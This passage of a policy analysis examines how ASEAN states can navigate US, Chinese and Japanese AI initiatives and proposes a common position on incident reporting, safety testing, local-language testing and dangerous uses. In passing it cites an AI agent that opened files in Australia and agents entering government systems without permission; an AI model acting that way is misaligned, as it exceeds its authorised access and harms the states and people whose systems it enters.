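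Marcos defends Pax Silica as a way to gain influence. "Members of ASEAN should not be only customers of AI," he said, according to the Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026). The Tarlac site could bring jobs and exports, but it is much less likely to give the Philippines influence over decisions about AI. Developers in California don't consult nickel refineries when they decide what a model will refuse to do. Several countries can refine minerals, so the site would not give Manila the kind of influence that ASML gives the Dutch government.

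Manila will have the most influence before it signs. It could ask for a clause requiring American developers to report AI incidents to the Philippines, or for help with testing models in Filipino. Both would cost the United States far less than the site and would benefit the Philippines even if the factories disappointed.

### Where Singapore's AI comes from

On 16 November, the day before Trump arrived in Manila, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring export licences for advanced AI chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The department said these countries posed a higher-than-normal risk that the chips would end up in prohibited destinations, above all China. The rule covered Singapore even though it was a founding signatory of Pax Silica.

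Singapore is the region's richest state and has its best-known language model, so it shows how much even a well-placed ASEAN member depends on others.

The most advanced AI chips mostly come from the American company Nvidia, which has TSMC make them in Taiwan with Dutch machines. According to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are in use there. Most of them go straight to other countries. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reported that, under a new US rule, American officials will judge licence applications case by case and consider how well the destination enforces its export controls. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded by offering to help with American checks on companies in Singapore.

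Many companies and ministries rent computing power from cloud providers instead of buying chips. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States from needing a licence if they report their shipments, and HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* names Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft among them. If Amazon and a Singaporean company order the same chips for neighbouring data centres, only the Singaporean company needs a licence. This gives customers another reason to choose an American supplier.

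The rule also requires data centres to get a licence if they give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Centres already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence. The requirement may matter even more to Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021.

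**Models.** American, Chinese and Japanese companies have all contributed to SEA-LION, the model that Southeast Asian governments most often describe as their own. The Singaporean programme behind it trained its first models from scratch but later adapted open models, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Sony has tested SEA-LION and given feedback on languages such as Tamil.

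| Layer | Main suppliers | If a supplier or its government cuts Singapore off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and TSMC | Existing chips keep working, but replacements may not arrive |
| Cloud services | American companies | Customers could lose access the same day |
| SEA-LION | Singapore, on American and Chinese foundations | Existing copies keep working, but a new version may need a different base |

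Dependence on cloud services is the most urgent to address because a supplier can withdraw them fastest. A health ministry can't replace Nvidia's chips, but it can keep copies of its data outside its main cloud and practise running essential services on another supplier's machines. It should also check that the second supplier doesn't rent those machines from the first.

### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

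China's main offer is membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters planned in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and the number later rose to 38. None of the first signatories was a member of the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is not a UN agency. Its main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. It is also meant to help members share technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research. Its objectives include safe AI, but these summaries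 do not mention testing models or reporting incidents.

At least seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed on the first day, according to The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*. Brunei and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

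Each signatory still has to ratify the agreement, and China became the first to do so in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but that date may apply only to Russia's own decree. A Cambodian official should therefore ask whether the organisation legally exists yet, who will pay for it and how it votes.

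WAICO could be very useful to a poor state. Alibaba's open models already help Singapore, and a Lao university could adapt one without asking permission. China's gains are less obvious than a mine or a lease. Each state that signs makes the organisation look more legitimate, and China, as host, can probably influence its standards. If WAICO's standard for hospital software matched what Chinese companies already sell, their products would work in Cambodia immediately, while competitors would have to redesign theirs.

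China also wants support for its view of technology controls. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping warned in Shanghai against stretching the idea of national security too far in AI. The Business Times interpreted this as a response to American policy. WAICO members do not have to repeat his warning, but if the organisation starts issuing political statements, smaller members will have to decide whether to object while also asking for help in Shanghai.

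ASEAN and China also issued a joint statement on their digital ecosystem in October 2024, the same week as the American statement on AI. The statement with China was broader, so WAICO is a better guide to what China now wants on AI.

### Japan's offer

Japan's approach is smaller and more closely tied to ASEAN's own institutions. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi proposed the Japan-ASEAN AI Co-Creation Initiative in October 2025 to expand joint research on AI and semiconductors. On 15 January 2026, ASEAN and Japanese digital ministers adopted a statement in Hanoi to put the initiative into practice.

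The first project is a language model for Khmer, which Japan and Cambodia agreed to develop together. Japan's minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said that ASEAN countries had "frankly voiced concerns" about relying too much on foreign systems, according to The Nation. A Khmer model built with Japan would still depend partly on a foreign government, but Cambodia could reduce that dependence by asking for the finished weights and the training data. With these, it could keep using and improving the model if the cooperation ended.

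The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026) contains more on safety than the summaries of WAICO or Pax Silica do. In it, the ministers commit to working with ASEAN's working group on AI on testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods, and to cooperating with the ASEAN AI Safety Network, including on training. This partly answers the question left open by Japan's newer safety partnership with ASEAN, because the network can cite a text in which Japan has already accepted it as a partner.

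Japan's priorities also appear in the text, which calls for officials to compare ASEAN's guide on generative AI with the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 agreed on in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. The text also supports "data free flow with trust", a Japanese idea for letting data cross borders under safeguards. About 10,000 Japanese companies operate in ASEAN, and compatible rules would make their work easier. ASEAN can accept these requests fairly easily because its own texts already favour voluntary codes and cross-border data flows.

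The Hanoi statement's weakness is its vague wording. Six of its sixteen points begin with "cooperate", and none includes a deadline, a budget or a number of people to train. A list of systems that Japanese and ASEAN testers had examined together would be good evidence that the statement was working. If, after a year, the two sides can report only meetings, it has probably failed.

### What Thailand and Singapore propose

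On 15 November 2026 Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, proposed that ASEAN write its own AI strategy. He told the summit in Manila that the strategy should put regional interests first, without members having to choose between the superpowers, according to Thai PBS World. His own conduct fits this, since in July he praised China's plan for WAICO in Shanghai, though Thailand was not among the first signatories, and in November he signed a trade deal with Trump.

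ASEAN already has guides and a roadmap, but they barely cover how a government should choose between suppliers or what it should do when one withdraws. Another strategy would be worth writing only if it filled such gaps. It could set common minimum terms for AI contracts, such as the right to recover data, test the system and be warned of incidents. These terms would be equally useful with an American or a Chinese company, so members could accept them without taking sides.

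In Jakarta on 17 June, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, warned against a narrow reading of "AI sovereignty", the idea that a country should control its own AI, because most countries cannot realistically own every layer from chips to applications. She said they should instead be able to govern AI, choose their own technology partners and build up domestic companies and skills, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026).

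Teo is right about the cost, since Laos would have to spend a large part of its national income on a chip industry and would still have to buy the machines abroad. But the American rule showed five months later that smaller states do not fully control their choice of partners either. Singapore has an interest in Teo's definition because it hosts data centres and plans to provide shared models for its neighbours. A Cambodian minister could accept her argument and still worry about depending on Singapore.

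The Thai and Singaporean positions are compatible. But the Thai proposal is so far one sentence in a speech, and it will probably go no further unless Singapore, the next chair, includes it among its priorities for 2027.

### What the US-China dialogue leaves to others

After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reported that China's statement the next day used a different name for the dialogue, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

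The reports describe no role for other states in the channel between the United States and China, and it is unconfirmed whether any government has asked for one. The channel should help if an American AI system damages something in China and the Chinese government needs to know it was an accident. If the same system damages a hospital in Vientiane, it is not obvious that the channel would help Laos, although the United States and China might learn of the problem before Laos does.

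If ASEAN asked for a seat in the channel between the United States and China, it would probably be refused. The two governments are more likely to share embarrassing details in private, and that openness benefits everyone if it prevents a war. ASEAN could instead ask each government to warn an ASEAN member within 24 hours of learning through the channel that an incident affects that member. Singapore could propose the same wording to both governments at their yearly summits with ASEAN. If only one accepted, the other would have to explain why it would not share such warnings.

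### How the region sees the two powers

The best-known evidence of opinion is the *State of Southeast Asia Survey*, published yearly by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore. The 2025 edition surveyed 2,023 people online that January and February. They worked in government, universities, think tanks, business, the media, civil society and regional organisations.

When asked in 2025 which side to choose "if ASEAN were forced to align itself with one of the strategic rivals", 52.3% of survey respondents chose the United States and 47.7% chose China. A year earlier, 50.5% of 1,994 respondents had chosen China. Japan was the most trusted major power in 2025, with about two-thirds of respondents confident that it would do the right thing for the world.

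These figures show an almost evenly divided region, but they are weak evidence about AI. The question doesn't mention technology and leaves out "neither", the answer most ASEAN governments would give. The respondents also aren't a random sample of officials. The 2025 survey came before Pax Silica, WAICO and the new chip rule, so a more recent edition would be more useful to anyone advising a minister. It would be better to ask officials which country's AI they would allow in a hospital or a defence ministry, and why.

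### Bargaining power or division

One view is that rivalry helps smaller states because each power has to outbid the others. The Lowy Institute argues that the Philippines has a rare advantage because most of its neighbours rely heavily on Chinese capital and technology, which is becoming a liability for anyone selling to the American defence industry. Cambodia has also benefited from the competition, with a seat in WAICO, a language project with Japan and a trade deal with the United States.

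The opposing view is that each offer draws members into a different camp. The known memberships give some support to this.

| ASEAN members | Signed Pax Silica | Signed WAICO | On the new US chip list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia, Malaysia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Vietnam | No | Yes | No |
| Thailand | No | No | Yes |
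| Timor-Leste | No | No | No |

"No" in the first two columns means no known signature, since press reports do not name every later signatory of either text. No ASEAN member is known to have signed both. The Business Times attributes the WAICO decisions to different development needs and technology partnerships rather than a regional split. This is plausible because Vietnam and Indonesia also have many American partners. The chip list doesn't match the two memberships either.

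The division is therefore shallow so far, and neither text forbids a state from joining the other. It could deepen if the powers start attaching conditions. Joanne Lin of ISEAS told See that ASEAN countries may not have to choose outright, but that the space for technological neutrality is "increasingly constrained". Chips, cloud services and applications depend on each other, so a decision about one can determine the others. Members would clearly be losing the freedom to deal with both powers if Washington refused a chip licence because a ministry used a Chinese model, or if WAICO set a standard that American systems couldn't meet.

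ASEAN members also have very uneven bargaining power. The Philippines has minerals and a location that the United States wants, Malaysia has data centres, and Singapore has skilled officials and a trusted legal system. Laos and Timor-Leste have much less to trade, so they lose most if each member bargains alone. According to SunStar (2026), Marcos said the leaders in Manila had agreed on the principle that ASEAN members should share in decisions on AI. The members with the most to offer could act on that principle by asking for incident warnings and test results on behalf of all eleven states. This would require little of them and give their poorer neighbours information those states could not obtain on their own.

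## Agreeing a common position among smaller states

All eleven ASEAN members have to agree on what to request before Singapore or the Philippines can ask for incident warnings on their behalf. Negotiating a common position takes months and usually weakens the text. Whether it is worth the effort depends partly on how reliably the members support the agreed position, but mostly on whether AI companies in California or Hangzhou would take notice.

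### Ways to combine

The obvious first step for a Southeast Asian government is to seek a joint ASEAN statement, which one ambassador, usually the chair's, reads out on behalf of all eleven members. Every member government must approve the text, so any one of them can block it or delay it until the meeting is over. ASEAN can also sponsor General Assembly resolutions, as it has on its nuclear-weapon-free zone since 2007, according to ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*.

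The Group of 77 (G77), which developing countries formed in 1964, is much larger and negotiates together with China. It also works by consensus, and its members care more about money and technology than about safety tests. China's presence creates a further difficulty for AI safety, because the group would need China's agreement to support a duty on developers, and China is one of the two countries whose companies such a duty would mainly affect.

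Singapore set up the Forum of Small States in 1992 as an informal group for countries that generally have fewer than ten million people. The group shares information and hears briefings, but rarely negotiates texts. An ambassador can quickly find co-sponsors from several continents there, but Indonesia and Vietnam are too populous to belong.

A government can also build a new coalition around one issue. The coalition can keep a strong text because it does not have to admit likely objectors, but it then has to win over everyone it left out.

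### What the votes add up to

| | Votes | Share of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | 11 | 5.7% |
| Alliance of Small Island States | 37 | 19.2% |
| Forum of Small States | 108 | 56.0% |
| Group of 77 | About 130 | About 67% |
| Majority, if every state votes | 97 | 50.3% |
| Two-thirds, if every state votes | 129 | 66.8% |

ASEAN needs 86 more votes for a majority and 118 more for two-thirds. The groups overlap, so their votes cannot be added together. ASEAN and the island states have 46 votes between them, counting Singapore and Timor-Leste, which belong to both, only once. The G77 has enough members to reach two-thirds alone, but one of them, Palestine, has no vote, and a few absences would leave the group short.

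In practice the thresholds are lower, because the Assembly counts only the states that vote yes or no. In November 2026 its Second Committee approved the draft on civilian AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, so 69 of the 136 votes counted would have been enough. How ASEAN's members voted is unconfirmed, but if all eleven had been among the 79 and had voted no instead, the result would have been 68 to 68, and a tied draft fails in committee. Eleven votes can matter a good deal on a divisive subject, but only as a sign of support on a text that passes by 160 votes.

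UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so they do not bind AI developers. The governments with the most power over OpenAI and Alibaba could vote for a resolution and then do nothing. A large majority can still make a refusal look bad, and ministries can copy the resolution's wording into their own laws and contracts.

### How often ASEAN's members vote alike

Chairil, Putri and Pertiwi (2022), in *Road to ASEAN Political Security Community Vision 2025*, examined 847 resolutions that the Assembly adopted by vote from 2011 to 2020. They measured unity with an agreement index:

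Agreement = [M − ½(T − M)] ÷ T

T is the number of members that voted yes, voted no or abstained, and M is the size of the largest of the three groups. The index is 100% when everyone votes the same way and zero when the three groups are equal. For example, Lim's *Most Asean nations back UN vote over Russia's Ukraine annexation* reported that seven of the ten members at the time voted in October 2022 to condemn Russia's referendums in occupied parts of Ukraine. The other three abstained, so the index for that vote is (7 − 1.5) ÷ 10, or 55%.

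ASEAN averaged 91.5% over the decade, but the average hides large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Law of the sea, outer space, transnational crime | 100% |
| Human rights | 82.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 81.7% |
| Armed conflict | 46.8% |

In Chairil and colleagues' figures, unity averaged 91.8% in the first five years and 91.3% in the second, and was highest in 2017. This hardly supports their warning that unity has declined since 2015.

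Later data look similar. The Lowy Institute's *Voting alignment* put each member's agreement with Southeast Asia as a whole at 94.1% to 96.2% in 2024, compared with 85.3% for India, the closest outside partner.

These numbers make ASEAN look more united than it is. The index leaves out absent members, and Myanmar missed 110 of the votes that Chairil and colleagues studied. A bigger problem is that the existing databases do not cover resolutions adopted by consensus, as Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022) point out in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*. The Assembly's main AI resolutions of 2024 and 2025 all passed that way, so voting data do not show which states fought over the text or what they removed from it.

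Research on the G77 has run into the same difficulty. *Endurance of the G77 in international relations* used decades of votes to argue that ideas from the global South help hold the bloc together. Draguljic and Anspach (2025), in *Southern Solidarity*, added interviews to the voting data. They concluded that the statistics overestimate solidarity, and some interviewees doubted that the coalition would last.

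The pattern of disagreement is more useful to a negotiator than the averages. ASEAN's members tend to split when a resolution names a country or when the great powers are on opposite sides. The index was 36% on human rights in Iran and about 49% on the conflict in Ukraine. Relations with China may matter too. Abb and Struever found that Southeast Asian states on better terms with China voted more like it from 1979 to 2010. This correlation doesn't show which came first, because states that already agree with China may also get on better with it.

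As an issue for ASEAN, AI is probably more like cybersecurity than armed conflict. On cybersecurity, members split over responsible state behaviour online, and Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar withheld their support. Chairil and colleagues attribute this to those governments' tight control of cyberspace. An AI text that avoids how governments police the internet, and does not name the United States or China, should therefore have a fair chance of support from all eleven members.

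### What makes a small delegation effective

Voting records cannot show who shaped a text, so researchers who study influence have to ask the people who negotiated it. The political scientist Diana Panke has combined interviews with diplomats and statistics on how active their delegations are. She found that small states take part less on average, largely because they have fewer staff and often wait longer for instructions from home. They do better when they focus on a few subjects, work through groups and bring expertise that others lack. Diplomats may overrate their own influence, which can bias the interview evidence.

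Kenya's work for the G77 on the AI resolution fits these findings. ASEAN could likewise give each subject to one delegation. Vietnam could lead on incidents because it already has a law on reporting them, and Singapore could lead on testing. Laos could send its one available diplomat to the meetings on languages and rely on its neighbours to cover the other meetings.

### The island states and 1.5°C

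The Alliance of Small Island States is the best-known example of weak states changing a global text. It dates from 1990 and has 39 members, two of which do not belong to the UN. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, the large economies settled on a warming limit of 2°C. The islands wanted 1.5°C because some of them might not survive 2°C, but they got only a promise to consider the lower figure in a later review.

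The small island states kept calling for a 1.5°C limit for six years. By 2015 a review had found that 2°C was not a safe limit. At the Paris summit that year, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought together a coalition that came to include the European Union and the United States. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. In return, the islands accepted a decision that the agreement's article on climate damage gives no basis for liability or compensation.

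Governments asked the UN's climate panel for a special report on the 1.5°C goal, and campaigners and courts now judge national plans against it. But large emitters still decide how much they emit. In 2024 the average temperature for a calendar year passed 1.5°C for the first time, and in January 2026 the United States left the agreement for a second time. One hot year does not breach a goal about long-term averages, but it suggests that the islands were more successful at getting the goal into the agreement than at limiting warming.

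The islands had a single number that anyone could remember and scientists could check. AI safety has no measure like global temperature, and "trustworthy AI" cannot be measured that way. A reporting deadline comes closer, because if governments asked developers to report incidents within 72 hours, they could count how often developers met the deadline.

The islands also needed rich partners and found them only after years of preparation. ASEAN probably can't wait six years for a rule on AI agents, so it should approach Australia and Japan before it finishes its text.

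### A nuclear-free zone without the nuclear powers

In December 1995 ten Southeast Asian states, seven of which were then ASEAN members, signed a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. It entered into force in March 1997. The ten promised not to make, acquire, station or test nuclear weapons, which was comparatively easy to agree on because none of them had any.

The treaty also has a protocol under which China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States would promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties. According to ASEAN, this is the only nuclear-weapon-free zone whose protocol the nuclear powers have not signed and ratified. The zone includes the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which have no clear boundaries in the South China Sea, and the nuclear powers worry about restrictions on their ships. The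 United States also objected to ambiguous language on port calls by ships that may carry nuclear weapons, according to NTI's *Southeast Asian Nuclear Weapon Free Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)*.

All five powers were due to sign the protocol in Phnom Penh on 12 July 2012. Davenport reported in *SE Asian Nuclear Protocol Falters* that ASEAN postponed the ceremony four days before it was due because France, Russia and the United Kingdom had submitted reservations. Kao Kim Hourn, the Cambodian official who announced the delay and who is now ASEAN's Secretary-General, hoped for a signing that November.

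For years ASEAN wanted all five nuclear powers to sign together without reservations. In July 2023 its foreign ministers agreed to explore letting willing powers sign one at a time. Two years later Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said that China and Russia had agreed to sign and that the United States was reviewing the treaty (The Star, *China, Russia to sign SEANWFZ treaty, US reviewing*, 2025). A week later he said that two or three other nuclear powers had been in touch (Nor Afandi, *China Willing To Sign SEANWFZ Treaty Without Reservation*, 2025). In May 2026 ASEAN's leaders were still inviting any power that was ready to sign. No power is known to have signed since then.

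AI puts ASEAN in a similar position, because the states that can agree most easily are not the ones that build the systems. If ASEAN asks developers for commitments, it should let each company sign as soon as it is willing. Waiting for all of them would give the most reluctant company a veto, just as waiting for all five powers gave France, Russia and the United Kingdom a veto. The risk is that the first company to sign gets good publicity for promising what it would have done anyway. China might gain in the same way from signing the protocol alone.

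### The missing communiqué of 2012

In the same week and city as the cancelled signing, ASEAN's foreign ministers failed to issue a joint communiqué for the first time in 45 years. The Philippines wanted the text to mention its standoff with China at Scarborough Shoal, and Vietnam wanted it to mention its own maritime complaints. Cambodia, which held the chair and had close ties to China, said that these were bilateral disputes and did not belong in an ASEAN text. Neither side gave way, so there was no communiqué even on the subjects where the ministers had already agreed.

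Indonesia's foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, then visited or called his colleagues, and within a week they agreed on six general principles for the South China Sea. The principles did not mention the shoal, and they showed that the members could still agree when a text left out the incident that divided them.

An AI position could fail in the same way. If a draft named the OpenAI agent that opened files in Australia, or the Chinese models that a ministry had found unsafe, at least one member would probably object to protect its relations with Washington or Beijing. The drafters should describe the type of incident and leave the examples for speeches. They should also issue the AI text separately, so that a dispute over the sea cannot block it. The chair also matters because it controls the draft, and Singapore is less likely than most members to let one power dictate the wording.

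### The call for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public campaign launched on 22 September 2025 during the Assembly's 80th session, has already suggested limits on the most dangerous uses of AI. Its launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), urged governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. The organisers wanted those limits to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". No such agreement was known at the start of December 2026.

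According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, as well as Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who now chair the UN's Scientific Panel. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

The campaign does not endorse a particular list of limits, which made it easier to sign but leaves governments most of the work of choosing them. Some of its examples are limits on what people do with AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or having it pose as a human. Others concern what the systems themselves do, such as agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

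The organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree. This is plausible for nuclear launch decisions, because the United States and China have already accepted that humans should make them. It is less plausible for mass surveillance, because all UNESCO members approved a recommendation against it in 2021 and several of them continued to practise it.

### A minimal position for ASEAN

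The four requests below would fit on one page. A developer could meet them without changing how it builds its models, except for the limits in the last row.

| Subject | Draft wording | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | "Developers should notify the affected state within 72 hours of finding that their AI system has entered its public systems without permission." | "States and developers should name contact points for AI incidents." |
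| Test results | "Developers should give any state where they offer an AI system the results of its safety tests, in confidence where necessary." | "Developers should publish summaries of their safety tests that non-specialists can use." |
| Languages | "Developers should test safeguards in the official languages of the states where they offer a system." | "States should share test questions and results in languages with little data." |
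| Most dangerous uses | "No one should use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, leave a decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI, or release AI agents able to disable essential services without effective human control." | "AI must not help anyone to make biological or chemical weapons." |

The predictions about supporters and objectors that follow come from members' laws and interests, since most governments have not commented on wording like this.

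**Incidents.** Vietnam could easily accept the first request because it has its own reporting law. Australia would be a natural supporter from outside, after its 84-day wait. Singapore might consider 72 hours too strict for the companies it hosts, and Myanmar might distrust any system that records failures on government computers. Under the draft, the notice would go only to the state concerned, which helps with Myanmar's worry. The fallback drops the deadline but still gives developers somebody to call.

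Indonesia and Malaysia would gain a lot from seeing companies' test results, because they have many users and no well-established institute of their own. The Philippines might hesitate to make demands of American companies while it is negotiating over the Tarlac site. Singapore's institute depends on developers' goodwill and may prefer to ask privately. A published summary would satisfy both countries, though companies would choose what went into it.

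No ASEAN government has an obvious reason to oppose requiring developers to test their AI systems in local languages. Vietnam has already proposed testing that takes account of local languages, and Japan has agreed to work with ASEAN on evaluation. The argument will be over who pays. Timor-Leste has only about 1.4 million people, so a developer told to test in Tetum might stop offering its chatbot there. Under the fallback, governments would prepare the test questions together and give them to developers.

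**Most dangerous uses.** ASEAN has gone further on these uses than its guides on AI suggest. In a July joint communiqué (ASEAN, 2025), its foreign ministers reaffirmed the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, expressed concern about autonomous weapons, and supported dialogue towards a "legally-binding instrument" on them. A member that approved this text would find it awkward to oppose the first part of the draft.

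The clause on AI agents is harder because the members would have to agree on what "effective human control" means. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand want companies to adopt agents and may fear that loose wording would cover ordinary business software. The nuclear clause concerns military AI, so ASEAN could put it to the Assembly's First Committee but not to the Global Dialogue. The fallback leaves out both clauses.

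The draft also leaves out mass surveillance and AI that pretends to be human. Both are serious and are on the red lines campaign's list. But a surveillance clause would bring in the arguments over domestic control that have divided ASEAN on cybersecurity, and could cause the other requests to fail. A government that cares about surveillance should pursue it with a different coalition, probably in the Assembly's human rights committee.

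Singapore, as chair, could circulate the page in January 2027, when the digital ministers usually meet. That would leave about four months before the Dialogue in New York. The foreign ministries should see it at the same time, because they instruct the ambassadors in New York. If all eleven members approve it by March, ASEAN can take it to the G77 and the Forum of Small States and ask individual states to co-sponsor it.

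If one member is still blocking the text in March, the rest should propose it in their own names. Under ASEAN's rules, they could not call it an ASEAN position, but they could still sponsor it together at the UN. The Nation reported that Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said in Jakarta in August 2026 that ASEAN should keep consensus but apply it flexibly. He also wanted ASEAN to work more closely with middle powers and the global South. A text with nine sponsors from ASEAN and ten from elsewhere would do more good than a unanimous statement that merely notes the importance of AI safety.

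### Whether coordination gives smaller states influence

The case for negotiating a common position rests on three claims: that smaller states want some of the same things from AI developers, that they can agree on them, and that their agreement makes developers more likely to comply. If any of these is false, a government should assign its few diplomats to other work.

ASEAN's smaller states do not at first seem to share interests in AI. Singapore hosts data centres and sells AI services to its neighbours. The Philippines wants American factories, and Laos mainly needs affordable tools that work in Lao. Chua and colleagues found that governments across the region recognise AI's importance but see it differently, and called the region's diversity a "double-edged sword". A ministry that expects AI to make its country richer may worry that safety demands will scare off investors.

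These differences would prevent agreement on a common AI law, but they matter much less for the four requests. Whatever a government thinks of AI's economic promise, it wants to know when a foreign agent has accessed its tax records, and it gains nothing from a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in Khmer but not in English. This shared interest is narrow, but a short list of requests can stay within it.

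A sceptic can question ASEAN's ability to agree by pointing to its failure to do so in 2012 and to the way consensus weakens duties into encouragement. Members' high scores for voting together at the UN are weak evidence against this, because governments usually give up nothing by casting a vote there. Even the foreign ministers' support for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons required little sacrifice, since few ASEAN armies have advanced ones.

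ASEAN members have agreed to concessions when the benefit was obvious, though. They opened their markets to one another through a free trade area, and in the nuclear treaty they permanently gave up an option that some of them might have wanted later. The draft position should be easier to agree on than either, because most of its requests are directed at developers. Agreement will be harder when ASEAN asks its own members to warn each other about incidents, as the protocol on neighbours' duties would require. It makes sense to begin with the requests to developers and use any success to argue for the rest.

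The weakest claim is that a common position would give smaller states leverage. The nuclear powers have declined for three decades to sign the protocol to ASEAN's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, even though ASEAN's members were united. AI developers answer to investors and to their home governments. Southeast Asia has over 700 million people, but many of them use free services, which limits the revenue a developer would lose by leaving. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, and an agreement with its developer would not control what happens to the copies.

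But great powers would have to give up military options under the nuclear protocol, while reporting an incident would take a developer a few hours and cause some embarrassment. Refusing eleven governments would also make news that rivals could use against the developer. Chua and colleagues cite a projection that the region's digital economy will reach almost $1 trillion by 2030. Only part of that will go to AI developers, but it is enough to make them want good relations with the ministries that buy software and license banks. Anthropic's chief executive has also asked the Security Council for international incident reporting, so at least one leading developer would find it hard to call the request unreasonable.

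This kind of leverage might get smaller states a phone call within three days, a summary of test results and better safeguards in Burmese. It would almost certainly not persuade a developer to delay a model it considered safe, even if the states disagreed, because the delay could cost billions of dollars and let competitors get ahead. To secure a delay, ASEAN would need the support of the American or Chinese government.

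The members can increase their leverage through procurement. If all eleven put the same notification clause in their contracts for AI services, a developer that refused it would lose eleven public-sector customers at once. In most cases, ministries could do this under existing procurement rules, without waiting for the UN. The members should also publish a list of other companies that have accepted the same duty voluntarily. If the list is still empty after a year, they will know that their common position has changed nothing and that they need either national laws or a larger partner.
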